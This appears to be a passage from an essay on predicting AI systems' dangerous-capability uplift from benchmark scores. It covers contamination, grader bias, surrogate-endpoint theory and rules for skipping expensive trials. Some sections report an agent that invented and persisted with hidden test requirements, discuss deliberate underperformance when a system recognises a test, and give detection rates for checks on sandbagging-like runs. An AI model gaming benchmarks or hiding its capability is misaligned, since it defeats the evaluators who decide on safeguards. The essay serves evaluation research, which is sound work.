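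| Task | Model | Uplift ratio | Statistically significant | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting acquisition plans, first report | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 | Yes | Not given |
| Drafting acquisition plans, later report | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | No | Not given |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | No | Not given |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | Yes | Not given |
| Reconstructing a virus | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.32 | Not given | Not given |
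| | Claude Opus 4 | 1.82 | Not given | Not given |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 | Not given | Not given |
| Planning attacks | Not listed | 0.94 | No | 15 teams |
| Research for biological threats | Not listed | 1.15 | No | 100 people |

Seven of the nine ratios are for named models, but they cover only four models, all from Anthropic, with three for each of the two tasks. Benchmark scores are easier to get than uplift ratios, because anyone with access to the four models can run the same tests on all of them. Pairing the scores with the ratios would give at most three pairs per task. If a usable pair must also have a known margin of error for the uplift, there are none, because the list has no sample size for any of the seven ratios.

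With only three models, even a variable that doesn't measure biological ability can correlate strongly with uplift. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, Claude Opus 4 in May and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The number of months since February has a correlation of 0.88 with their uplift on reconstructing a virus. Any benchmark on which successive models score higher would rank the three in order of release, and random scores would do so one time in six.

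Measurement error makes the figures even less useful. The two reports on drafting plans give figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that differ by 0.6, while the best and worst of the three models in the later report differ by 1.0. Much of the apparent difference between models could therefore be noise or a change in how Anthropic ran the trial.

Combining the two tasks would give six or seven results, but those results would not be independent, and ratios are not comparable between tasks with different baselines.

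More trials could solve the problem if they tested models separately. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create VCT and $2.9 million to create LAB-Bench, according to METR. The essay describes the need for skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money, and suggests running about two trials a year to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model. It also notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so letting participants use another model adds little to the total.

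Measuring each model separately requires more people because each model needs its own group. Dividing the 77 people in the AI group among three developers would have left about 26 per developer, and at the observed completion rate each group would have had one or two successes. A trial of four models with 77 people each and one shared comparison group of 76 would require 384 people. Two such trials a year would produce eight pairs in the first year, although sharing a comparison group would make the errors within each trial correlated. Measuring outcomes with higher success rates, such as growing cells, would make each pair more precise.

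### Cybersecurity

The list from Vaccaro and colleagues contains only one trial with people on cyberattacks. Meta had 62 of its own volunteers attempt a cybersecurity challenge in more than one stage. Meta reported no significant effect, and the list gives no uplift ratio, so the trial adds no usable pair. Practice could also have affected the later results, because the same people took part in every stage.

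Researchers in this field could collect pairs of proxy and target scores more easily if the target were an attack that the AI system carries out alone. The proxy could be a set of short hacking challenges, and the target a long exercise in a simulated company network. Neither needs volunteers, so a team could run both on dozens of systems, including old ones that are still available. The estimated link would apply to autonomous attacks, but predicting how much a system helps a novice attacker would still require trials with novices.

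## Why a link that held before can fail for a new system

Even with results from dozens of systems, an evaluator has to predict the target for a new one. The prediction works only if the benchmarks measure the new system the same way as the old ones, and if a given capability still leads to the same target result. Developers keep changing how they build systems, so either condition can fail.

### Measurement invariance

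Statisticians call the condition on the benchmarks *measurement invariance*. It holds if systems with the same latent capability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the formal definition, which in the notation used here is

F(y | θ, g) = F(y | θ)

where F is the distribution of the scores y, and g is the group, such as a developer or a training method. For someone who already knows a system's capability, knowing its group must not improve the prediction of its scores.

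In the linear model, invariance applies to each part of the equation

y_k = ν_k + λ_k θ + e_k

The intercept ν_k (nu) is the expected score of a system with capability 0. It was missing from the earlier equations because standardising the scores made it zero. A weaker condition, *metric invariance*, requires only the loadings λ_k to be the same in every group. An extra unit of capability then adds the same amount to the score in every group, but a new system can still score higher or lower than an old system of equal capability. Predicting the target from a score therefore also requires equal intercepts.

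Sühr and colleagues argue that we can't assume invariance between language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data. They also cite a study in which image classifiers kept the same ranking on recreated versions of two well-known tests, although their accuracy changed. A stable ranking is enough for a leaderboard but not for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, which depends on the model's level of capability.

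The link z = α + βθ + u also has to stay the same. The analyst will estimate θ wrongly if a benchmark's intercept or loading changes, and will predict z wrongly if α or β changes, even with a perfect estimate of θ.

### Leaked questions and training aimed at the test

A system trained on a benchmark's questions can recall the answers. This raises the benchmark's intercept for that system, so the evaluator overestimates its capability and the danger. In the made-up example, a leak that raised the score on benchmark A from 0.5 to 1.5 would raise the estimated capability from 0.50 to 1.10. With a ρ of 0.9, the estimated chance of exceeding the danger threshold would rise from 0.2 to 3.0 percent.

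The error goes the other way if the leak affected the older systems that people used in trials. Their scores would be too high for the uplift they gave, so the fitted link would predict too little uplift for a new system that was not trained on the questions.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes leaks from "benchmaxxing", training aimed at a benchmark without access to its test questions. It describes recent audits in which an agent, in 23 percent of its attempts, stated hidden test requirements that nobody had given it. The agent's predecessor never did this. The new agent also kept following those requirements after the auditors changed the task to contradict them. In a separate experiment on 20 benchmarks and four public base models, some models wrote out complete test questions, with options and answers, that were not in their input.

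The paper proposes an adjusted score that marks every leaked question as wrong. Suppose a system answers 150 of 200 questions correctly, and 40 of those 150 had leaked. Its score falls from 75 to 55 percent. This adjustment is probably too harsh, since the system might have answered some of the 40 correctly without the leak. Its score on the 160 clean questions is 69 percent, which is a better estimate if the leaked questions were of ordinary difficulty.

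Leaks also make a benchmark less informative. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that contaminated questions had lower difficulty and discrimination than others. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that much of the remaining information then lies in a few hard questions that have not leaked. An analyst who keeps using the old loading gives the leaked benchmark too much weight.

Training aimed at a benchmark is harder to recognise, because it leaves no copied text and the skill may be real but narrow. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) says that there is no standard way to tell whether a high score on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, comes from broad skill, limited skill, adaptation to the test's format, contamination or a mixture. It tests whether the gain carries over to other coding tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution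 of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also compares benchmarks, looking for scores that became inflated after a benchmark's release. Such comparisons work when scores rise on one benchmark but not on the others. If a developer trains for a format that all the benchmarks share, the scores rise together, and the latent-variable model attributes the rise to capability.

### A grader that misjudges the new system

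An automatic grader can also break invariance. The table works through the example from Schultzberg in which a grader's sensitivity, the share of good answers it passes, is three percentage points lower for the new version of a system than for the old one. The grader passes 5 percent of bad answers from either version.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 63% | 65% |
| Good answers that the grader passes | 90% of 63 = 56.70 | 87% of 65 = 56.55 |
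| Bad answers that the grader passes | 5% of 37 = 1.85 | 5% of 35 = 1.75 |
| Score | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The true gain of 2.0 points is measured as a loss of 0.25 points. If sensitivity were 90 percent for both versions, the new version would score 60.25 percent and the measured gain would be 1.7 points, or 0.85 times the true gain. A link estimated with the same grader would account for this reduction. The three-point difference in sensitivity lowers the measured gain by another 1.95 points, which the link does not account for.

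Here the evaluator would underestimate the new system. If the grader preferred the new system's style, the evaluator would overestimate it. If the same grader marks every benchmark, the scores can agree and all be wrong. Having people grade a sample would reveal this, but estimating the difference in sensitivity to within 3 points would take roughly 870 good answers from each version. If the evaluator knows only that the grader's accuracy on the two versions differs by at most 3 points, then by Schultzberg's formula, the true change could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

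### Refusals

Refusals lower a system's scores without lowering its capability. Suppose the target is how much a system could help people with its safeguards off, but the evaluator tests the public version. If refusals reduce all three scores in the made-up example by 1, the estimated capability falls from 0.50 to −0.54, and the predicted target falls with it. In the model, these refusals correspond to a drop in the benchmarks' intercepts.

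Refusals that lower a benchmark score are usually easy to see in the transcripts. They also leave a pattern in the scores, because the system fails easy questions that sound dangerous while passing harder ones that sound harmless. The remedy is to test the version of the system that matches the target. If the target is the help that ordinary users get, refusals lower that too, but not necessarily by as much as they lower the benchmark score, since users can rephrase a request and each benchmark question is normally asked only once.

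A system could also score below its true capability by recognising a test and deliberately doing worse, which would probably leave fewer visible signs than a refusal does.

### Better tools and more skilled users

People can learn to get better results from a system whose benchmark scores stay the same. They may write better prompts, connect it to laboratory software or use a product that breaks a long task into steps. These changes raise α in the link, or β if more capable systems benefit more. A model fitted to older trials then underestimates the target.

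Suppose that better tools raise the target by one standard deviation for every system. The new system in the made-up example still has an estimated capability of 0.50, but its expected target rises from 0.45 to 1.45. With a ρ of 0.9, its chance of exceeding the danger threshold is now about 16 percent, while the old link still gives 0.2 percent.

This error can't be detected from the benchmark scores, because nothing about them has changed. In new trials, results would be consistently higher than predicted. Including an older system in each new trial would help identify the cause. If the older system also gives more uplift than it used to, the cause is probably the tools or the participants.

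Running the benchmarks with the tools people now use reduces the problem but may not remove it. The tools might add only 5 points to a quiz score but double the success rate in the laboratory, or they might raise the score a lot and the success rate only a little. The old link stays valid only if the tools raise the scores and the target in the same proportion as an increase in capability would. A benchmark run without people also can't measure how skilled the users have become.

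Changes outside the system can also lower uplift. If ordinary search engines start to include good AI-written answers, the comparison group does better and uplift falls, although people with the system are as able to do harm as before. An evaluator who records the success rates of both groups can tell whether uplift fell because the comparison group improved or because the system became less helpful.

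### A new mix of abilities

A capability scale can combine several abilities into one number because they rose together in past systems. A new training method may improve one ability much more than the others. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, did best in quantitative subjects such as mathematics and physics and worse in subjects such as moral disputes. The paper suggests that apparent general reasoning ability often reflects uneven exposure to subjects in training.

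A benchmark's composition can hide such a change. MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, according to Sühr and colleagues. A model that gained 10 percentage points in law and lost 30 in chemistry would answer about 85 more questions correctly overall, even though it had become worse at chemistry, which matters more for laboratory work.

Suppose a benchmark score is the average of reasoning ability and practical knowledge, while the target equals practical knowledge alone. In past systems, reasoning and practical knowledge were always equal, so the score predicted the target perfectly. A new method produces a system with 2.0 in reasoning and 0.5 in practical knowledge. Its score is 1.25, so the link predicts a target of 1.25, but the true value is 0.5. Another system with 0.5 in reasoning and 2.0 in practical knowledge gets the same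 score and prediction, but its true target is 2.0.

The direction of the error therefore depends on which ability improved. In a one-factor model, the improvement changes both the loadings and the link. Separate benchmarks for reasoning and practical knowledge would show this change as an unusual profile of scores, but if every benchmark mixes the two abilities in the same proportion, the change will not be visible in the scores.

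### The surrogate paradox

In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. The simplest cause is a harmful effect that bypasses the surrogate, which may be what happened in the arrhythmia trial. But the paradox can occur even if the whole effect passes through the surrogate, as in this made-up case with 100 patients of two types:

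| | 80 patients | 20 patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug's effect on the surrogate | +1 point | −2 points | +0.4 points |
| Effect of one point on survival | +1 month | +10 months | +2.8 months |
| Drug's effect on survival | +1 month | −20 months | −3.2 months |

The drug shortens life by 3.2 months, because it lowers the surrogate in the few patients whose survival depends most on that surrogate. Someone who knew only the two averages would multiply 0.4 by 2.8 and expect the drug to extend life by about 1.1 months.

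*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) attributes the paradox to an unobserved final outcome and an unmeasured factor that confounds the relation between surrogate and outcome. The paradox can occur even when the surrogate is strongly correlated with the outcome or is known to have a positive causal effect on it.

Hughes and colleagues list three conditions that together do rule it out:

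- Patients with higher surrogate values do at least as well on the outcome, in both the treated and the untreated group.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, so that at every level at least as many treated as untreated patients are above it.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

If all 100 patients in the example had started with the same surrogate value, the drug would fail the condition on the whole distribution, because it lowers the value for 20 of them. Researchers can check that condition from surrogate data alone, but the other two require data on the outcome.

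For dangerous capabilities, the worrying case is a benchmark score that falls while the danger rises. Suppose each point on a biology quiz normally adds 0.5 percentage points to novices' success rate. A developer removes some hazardous knowledge from a model, and its quiz score drops by 4 points, which should lower the success rate by 2 percentage points. But the same update also makes the model better at understanding badly worded questions, which raises the success rate by 5 percentage points. Novices' success rate therefore rises by 3 percentage points, even though the lower quiz score makes the model look safer.

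### Links that differ between classes

Medicine has good evidence that a surrogate can work for one class of treatments and not for another. Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships*, give an example from advanced colorectal cancer. An early analysis of modern chemotherapy found that a treatment's effect on the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies was strongly associated with its effect on survival. A later analysis that included targeted drugs found a weaker association. Targeted drugs work by a different mechanism, and some are recommended only for patients whose tumours lack certain mutations, so the patients differ too.

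An analyst could estimate the link separately in each class, but most classes have few trials. Pooling everything assumes that the classes are the same. Papanikos and colleagues developed two models that lie between these extremes. In both, class j has its own link,

effect on outcome = α_j + β_j × effect on surrogate + error

In the full-sharing model, the slopes β_j come from a common normal distribution, which pulls each estimate towards the average. Suppose one class has an estimated slope of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.3, and slopes across classes have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Weighting each value by its precision gives

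(0.2/0.09 + 0.8/0.04) / (1/0.09 + 1/0.04) = 0.62

The estimate moves most of the way to the average because the class's own data are weak. In the partial-sharing model, a class's slope may come from the common distribution or be independent of it, and the data determine the probability of each.

Papanikos and colleagues compared these models with separate analyses on simulated data from five classes. When the true slopes were similar (0.40 to 0.60), sharing narrowed the prediction intervals by 7 percent with 16 trials per class, by 20 percent with 8, and by about a third with 4 to 10. In another simulation, one class had a slope of 0.60 and the others had slopes of 1.55 to 1.70. With 4 to 10 trials per class, the typical error in the slopes was slightly larger with full sharing (0.21) than with separate analyses (0.20). Partial sharing gave the smallest error (0.18).

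The unusual class had only four trials in that simulation, and the partial-sharing model still assigned an 80 percent probability that its slope belonged with the others. The method is therefore worst at recognising an unusual class when the class is new, which is the case that matters most for AI.

In *Methods of multi-indication meta-analysis for health technology assessment*, Glynn, Saramago and colleagues (2025) simulated a drug used for several types of cancer and found that mixture models did not do significantly better than simpler ways of sharing information across cancers. Their mixtures shared information about the drug's effects on survival, while those of Papanikos and colleagues shared information about the slope of the link, so the results don't directly conflict. Glynn and colleagues also studied the case in which the cancer of interest has no survival data and one cancer differs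 sharply from the rest. Models that used a surrogate showed promise in correcting the bias in that case, but the simulated conditions were ideal for surrogates.

For AI, the classes could be model families or training methods. The first system in a new class has no trials, so sharing has to rely on the assumption that its slope comes from the same distribution as the others. This makes the prediction more uncertain, especially for systems far from the average, such as the most advanced ones. With a mean slope of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3 between classes, the prediction error in the made-up example would rise from 0.54 to 0.57 for a capability of 0.5, but from 0.54 to 0.81 for a capability of 2.

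A rule that ignores the classes can approve too many harmful changes. Schultzberg applied a rule fitted to pooled data, with a 5 percent limit on harmful releases, to a class of changes whose own link was very weak. Of the changes the rule approved in that class, 10.6 percent were harmful. A rule fitted to that class alone sent every change to a live experiment.

### Leaving out one developer at a time

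An analyst can simulate the arrival of an unfamiliar system by removing all of one developer's systems, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the removed results. Removing one system at a time is too easy a test because similar systems from the same developer stay in the data. If the model is sound, about 95 percent of the removed results should fall inside their 95 percent prediction intervals. Errors that mostly have the same sign for one developer suggest that its systems have a different intercept, and errors that grow with capability suggest a different slope.

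*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) held out a whole model family in a simpler problem, predicting models' full benchmark scores from a tenth of the questions. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.91. This is encouraging for measuring a new family on existing benchmarks, but it doesn't test the link between those benchmarks and anything outside them.

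The test can't be run on the uplift ratios that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, because leaving out Anthropic would leave no named models to fit. Even with data from several developers, the test would cover only the kinds of difference that already exist between them.

### Comparing questions between groups

Another check looks for questions that are unusually easy or hard for one group of systems after allowing for the group's overall capability. Psychologists call this *differential item functioning*. The analyst fits an item response model to each group and uses a set of stable questions, called anchors, to put both groups on the same scale. If the anchors are 0.5 units easier for one developer's systems and another question is 2.0 units easier, the unexplained shift is 1.5 units. The question may have leaked, or the developer's systems may be good at that topic.

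Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied this check to translated benchmarks, using about 100 models. On a mathematics test in 11 languages, the ranking of questions by difficulty was moderately stable, with an agreement of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking by discrimination was much less stable, at 0.19. They traced the instability to particular questions that shifted in translation rather than to a general effect of each language. Discrimination corresponds to the loading, so loadings estimated in one setting may not hold in another. However, differences between developers may be smaller or larger than those between languages.

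The check needs many systems in each group. With 20 systems from one developer, the share that answer a question correctly has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The check also needs a correction for the number of questions, because testing all 1,273 biology questions in WMDP at the usual 5 percent level would flag about 64 by chance. If every question has become easier by the same amount, the anchors have too, and the analyst sees only a more capable group.

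### Inspecting misfit

A new system's scores may be inconsistent with each other. In the made-up example, benchmarks B and C alone predict a score of 0.40 on benchmark A, with a prediction error of 0.64. A leaked score of 1.5 is above the prediction by 1.7 times that error, which is suspicious but not rare. If many other benchmarks had measured the capability almost exactly, the prediction error would be 0.44, and the same score would be too high by 2.5 times the error. Extra benchmarks do little to make up for a weak link, but they make this check more sensitive.

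Single questions provide more detail. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Their model places AI models and questions on a map, and a model is more likely to answer a question correctly if the two are close together:

log(p/(1 − p)) = model's overall level + question's easiness − distance

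Of two models with almost identical accuracy, 64.97 and 64.85 percent, one was better at the order of adjectives and the other at logical deduction. Some patterns in the models' answers had little to do with ability. On a navigation task, the questions clustered by whether the correct answer was "Yes" or "No", so models differed in how well they did on each group. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated contribution of such tendencies, two models whose totals differed by only 14 questions moved hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking.

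Misfit therefore shows that something differs between systems, but the analyst still has to find out what. The clustering by correct answer was stronger when evaluators scored the option letter than when they scored its text, so part of the misfit came from the scoring method.

### Two item response audits

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the responses of 114 models to look for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks. For each question, they checked whether stronger models agreed with the key more or less often than weaker ones. Of the 200 questions with the strongest evidence that stronger models agreed less often, 95 percent had a wrong key.

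The wrong keys can also be used to test for contamination, because a capable model that had never seen them should usually disagree with them. On benchmarks of preferences between answers, one leading reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with 78 percent of the wrong keys, compared with 38 percent for its peers. Land and Bikel stress that response data can't distinguish accidental contamination from optimisation for the benchmark, and that neither is proven.

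The audit method has other limits. GPT-5.4, a language model, decided which answer keys were wrong, though removing it from the 114 models barely changed the results. If weak models guess and strong models all choose the same tempting wrong answer, a correct key looks like a wrong one. The audit also needs many models, but evaluators have often tested only a handful on a new benchmark of dangerous capabilities. Among the 100 most suspicious questions, the share with wrong keys fell from 98 percent with all the models to 85 percent with 15 and 71 percent with 7.

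Fonseca Rivera and colleagues audited the systems instead of the questions. They instructed models to respond with maximum caution on all or part of HarmBench, then checked whether each pattern of answers was plausible for a model at that overall level. When set to flag 10 percent of normal models, the check caught 90 to 97 percent of the runs in which only part of the answers had changed. It caught only 35 percent of the runs in which the instruction applied throughout, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model at a different level. Comparing each model with its own earlier results caught 84 percent of these uniformly cautious runs.

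The comparison that works best against uniform changes needs earlier results, which a new system doesn't have when it first arrives. If 5 of 100 systems behaved abnormally and the check caught 95 percent of them, about two thirds of its alarms would still be false. The experiment used models that followed a simple instruction, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't claim that the check would catch a model trained to evade it. They add that future models will need their own calibration.

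### Failures that leave no trace in the proxies

The constants α and β and the spread of u appear only in the equation for the target. For a system without a trial, that equation drops out of the likelihood, so the system's benchmark scores are equally probable under any values of the three. In the example with better tools, the scores on A, B and C are identical whether the chance of exceeding the danger threshold is 0.2 percent or 16 percent, so they cannot be used to distinguish the two cases.

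Benchmark scores alone can't reveal a new ability that raises the target but isn't measured by any benchmark, or an effect on the target that bypasses the proxies, as in the surrogate paradox. They also can't separate a change in capability from an error that shifts every benchmark in the same way. Grader bias, refusals and training for a common format can all cause such errors, although people can look for them in the transcripts, the grading and the training data.

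Tests of the proxies and tests of prediction can therefore give conflicting results. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that structural tests, which examine how scores relate to each other, conflicted with predictive tests for economic benchmarks. It also cites a 2025 review in which only 53 percent of benchmark papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

Results from other systems don't solve the problem if none of them resemble the new one. Schultzberg proves this for a rule that releases changes without a live experiment when their scores are good enough. The developer's observations of the changes that did get an experiment are consistent with any rate of harm, from 0 to 100 percent, among the changes released without one. The developer can learn the actual rate only by running the experiment on some of the changes that the rule would have released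 without it.

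## Deciding between the proxy estimate and the expensive test

An evaluator with benchmark scores and an estimated link between them and the target still has to decide whether to run the expensive test. A *clearing rule* sets the criterion for that decision before the scores come in. The evaluator chooses a limit, such as 1 percent, and skips the test only if the estimated probability that the target exceeds the danger threshold is below that limit. The evaluator tests every system that does not clear, and some of these may turn out to be safe.

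In the made-up example, a system is dangerous if z exceeds 2. To keep the risk below 1 percent, the predicted target must be at least 2.326 prediction errors below 2. When ρ is 0.9, the prediction error is 0.540, so the predicted target can be at most 2 − 2.326 × 0.540 = 0.744. Dividing by 0.9 gives 0.83, the highest estimated capability that the evaluator can clear. The table repeats the calculation for lower values of ρ.

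| ρ | Highest capability cleared | Share of reference population cleared | Risk for the system at 0.50 | Decision on that system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.2% | Clear |
| 0.5 | −0.11 | 45% | 2.4% | Test |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | 20% | 2.7% | Test |
| 0 | None | 0% | 2.3% | Test |

The system at 0.50 passes only if ρ is at least about 0.77. An observed correlation of 0.8 from eight trials would be far too uncertain to establish that.

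An evaluator who is unsure of ρ should average the risk over its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If ρ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, the risk is (0.2 + 2.4)/2 = 1.3 percent, and the system fails. It would pass if the evaluator were at least 64 percent sure that ρ is 0.9.

Calculating the risk from an average ρ can give a very different answer from calculating the risk at each ρ and averaging the results. For a system with an estimated capability of −0.5, the risks at ρ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5 average 0.27 percent, but the risk at the average ρ of 0.7 is 0.09 percent. With a limit of 0.2 percent, a system that should be tested would skip the test if ρ were averaged first.

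If the benchmarks measured θ perfectly, the highest capability cleared would rise from 0.83 to 1.10 when ρ is 0.9, but only from −0.11 to −0.03 when ρ is 0.5.

The limit must also be lower than the risk for a typical system, or the benchmarks may not matter. With a limit of 3 percent and a ρ of 0, the evaluator would clear every system, because each would have the same 2.3 percent risk whatever its scores. That 2.3 percent comes from an assumption about the reference population, so a rule with a high limit can depend almost entirely on a guess about how common dangerous systems are.

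### The surrogate threshold effect

Medical statisticians call this kind of boundary the *surrogate threshold effect*. It is the smallest treatment effect on the surrogate that lets them predict, with a stated confidence, an effect on the outcome. For dangerous capabilities, the boundary is a maximum rather than a minimum, because low scores are reassuring.

Schultzberg uses two such boundaries to sort changes to an AI product into three groups. Developers release a change if its offline test score is high enough, drop it if the score is low enough, and run a live experiment if the score is in between. In the customer-support agent example, they accept at most a 10 percent chance of being wrong in either direction.

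The average past change raised the test score by 0.5 points and the share of customers whose problem the agent solved by 0.05 points. Each further point on the test raises the expected effect on customers by 0.093 points, with a prediction error of 0.216. To be 90 percent sure that a change helps, developers need a predicted effect of at least 1.28 × 0.216 = 0.277 points. The test score therefore has to rise by

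0.5 + (0.277 − 0.05)/0.093 = 2.94 points

The same calculation for harmful changes gives a lower boundary of −3.02 points. About 14 percent of changes score above the upper boundary and 6 percent below the lower one, so the developers still need an experiment for the other 80 percent. That is a modest reduction in experiments, even though the link is fairly strong, with an R² of 0.6. They could decide 43 percent of changes without an experiment if the R² were 0.9, but only 3 percent if it were 0.3.

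The 10 percent limit applies to a change exactly at the boundary. Most released changes score higher, and on average 4.9 percent of them are harmful. This margin below the limit shrinks if developers keep adjusting a change until it just passes. A developer who retrained a model until its biology score fell just below a clearing level would use up the margin in the same way.

With a three-way rule for dangerous capabilities, a developer could also skip the trial for systems at the top of the scale. Suppose the developer agrees to apply full precautions to any system that is more likely than not to be dangerous. In the made-up example, those are systems with an estimated capability above 2.22 if ρ is 0.9, or above 4 if ρ is 0.5. The developer would then need the trial only for systems between this upper boundary and the lower one.

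These boundaries are correct only if the link is correct. Schultzberg simulated rules meant to limit the rate of letting through harmful changes to 5 percent, using a link estimated from past changes. With 100 past changes, 20 percent of the rules exceeded the limit, and with 400, 6 percent did. The worst rule had an error rate of 16.8 percent.

Even a well-estimated correlation can produce a rule that releases too many harmful changes. In another simulation, one in five changes came from a hidden group in which the relationship between the proxy and the outcome was weaker and shifted. The estimated R² was 0.34, close to the true 0.33, but 26 percent of released changes were harmful, when the limit was 10 percent. For an AI evaluator, the hidden group might be systems trained in a new way.

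### A precise test that cleared nothing

The 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy that Schultzberg analysed illustrate the use of a decision rule when the proxy is only weakly related to the outcome. Clarity ratings and click rates were both measured precisely, but differences in clarity explained very little of the variation in click differences (corrected R² = 0.023).

The link was so weak that a new headline would have to score 134 points higher than the old one on the 0-to-100 clarity scale before the developers could be 90 percent sure that it attracted more clicks. The largest possible difference is 100 points, so the rule required a real test in all 183 cases.

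A clearing rule should behave this way when the proxy is uninformative. The result doesn't rule out a useful link for some kinds of headline. Schultzberg divided the cases into ten groups by how the wording had changed, and R² reached 0.15 in one group. But each group had only 9 to 27 cases, and none gave clear evidence of a link. An evaluator with a few uplift trials has less data than the smallest group.

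### Fixed cut-offs for the correlation

Some authorities judge the surrogate itself before looking at any particular result. *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (IQWiG, 2011), from Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, proposes cut-offs for the correlation between treatment effects. If the studies behind a surrogate are highly reliable, the surrogate is proven valid when the lower confidence limit of the correlation is at least 0.85, and proven invalid when the correlation is 0.7 or less.

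Between the two cut-offs, IQWiG uses the surrogate threshold effect. If the whole 95 percent confidence interval for a drug's effect on the surrogate lies beyond the threshold, the result can count as proof of a benefit. If only the 80 percent interval does, it can count as an "indication", a weaker grade of evidence. Less reliable studies lower the grade further.

This procedure is stricter than the clearing rule when applied to the made-up system with a ρ of 0.9. The 95 percent interval for the system's capability extends to 1.20, above the threshold of 1.10 for a perfectly measured capability, so the system fails the stricter check. The 80 percent interval ends at 0.96, so the system would get an indication of safety. The system passes the clearing rule because that rule combines the uncertainty about capability with the uncertainty in the link, whereas the German procedure requires a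 separate safety margin for each.

The institute treats its numbers as a proposal. Its report found no generally accepted threshold in the literature, and none of the 21 publications it examined on colon and breast cancer consistently met recognised quality criteria. IQWiG's *General Methods* (2025) repeats that no criterion is generally accepted, and its section on surrogates gives no numerical cut-off. It still relies first on the correlation between treatment effects and uses the threshold effect when that correlation is too low. It normally requires validation with comparable treatments, such as drugs that work in a similar way. An evaluator who followed this principle would not apply a link estimated on ordinary chatbots to agents that run laboratory equipment.

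A fixed cut-off for ρ is easy to check and hard to adjust after seeing a result, but it can give the wrong answer for a particular system because it ignores how far that system is from being dangerous. In the made-up example, if ρ is 0.85, which meets the German standard, a system with an estimated capability of 1.5 has a risk of about 12 percent, far too high to clear it. If ρ is 0.5, which fails the standard, a system with an estimated capability of −1 has a risk of only 0.2 percent.

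### Setting the limit from the costs of error

The limit can come from comparing what the test costs with what a mistake costs. Suppose the test always identifies a dangerous system and the developer then prevents the harm. Skipping the test saves its cost but risks the harm, so the two options are equally good when

limit = cost of the test / expected cost of clearing a dangerous system

The Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. If testing has no other costs, a 1 percent limit makes sense only if clearing a dangerous system causes about $190 million of damage on average.

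The damage could easily be greater. Suppose releasing a dangerous system without precautions adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an outbreak that costs a trillion dollars. The expected damage is then $1 billion, and the limit falls to 0.19 percent. The made-up system at 0.50 has a risk of 0.204 percent even with the strong link, so it would now get the expensive test.

If waiting for the trial costs the developer another $100 million, however, the limit rises to about 10 percent, and the evaluator would clear this system with any of the links in the table. The developer pays for the delay, but other people would suffer most of the harm, which is a good reason not to let developers set the limit alone.

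A test that often misses dangerous systems is also worth less. The Active Site trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a test detects 36 percent of dangerous systems, the limit in the outbreak example rises from 0.19 to 0.53 percent. A low detection rate may justify skipping a small trial, but it also strengthens the case for paying for a larger one.

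### Proxy tests in company and public policy

AI developers already use benchmarks to decide which models need closer study, but they seldom say how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't check whether a benchmark result justifies skipping the expensive test.

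Microsoft's policy uses benchmarks of general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering, as "leading indicators" of which models need a deeper assessment. The policy is meant to detect more specific dangers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of its cyber thresholds, which concerns "meaningful uplift" to attackers with low to medium skill. Using the indicators to screen out models assumes that no model with ordinary general abilities gives attackers that much help, but a specialised model could.

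Jackson and colleagues think many industry thresholds are only weakly connected to evidence. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and Magic heavily emphasise quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other developers.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes a common way to clear models called *relative capability assessment*. The developer compares a new model with one it has already judged safe. The new model passes if it scores consistently lower on relevant benchmarks, or if it scores about the same and will have the same safeguards.

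This comparison doesn't need an exact slope, but it does assume that a lower score means less danger and that the benchmarks cover whatever makes a model dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum recognises exceptions, such as a model with a new ability to interpret images of laboratory work, which might need a full assessment even if its general scores are below the frontier. The group also recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader capabilities. These help to measure θ but do not establish the link between θ and uplift.

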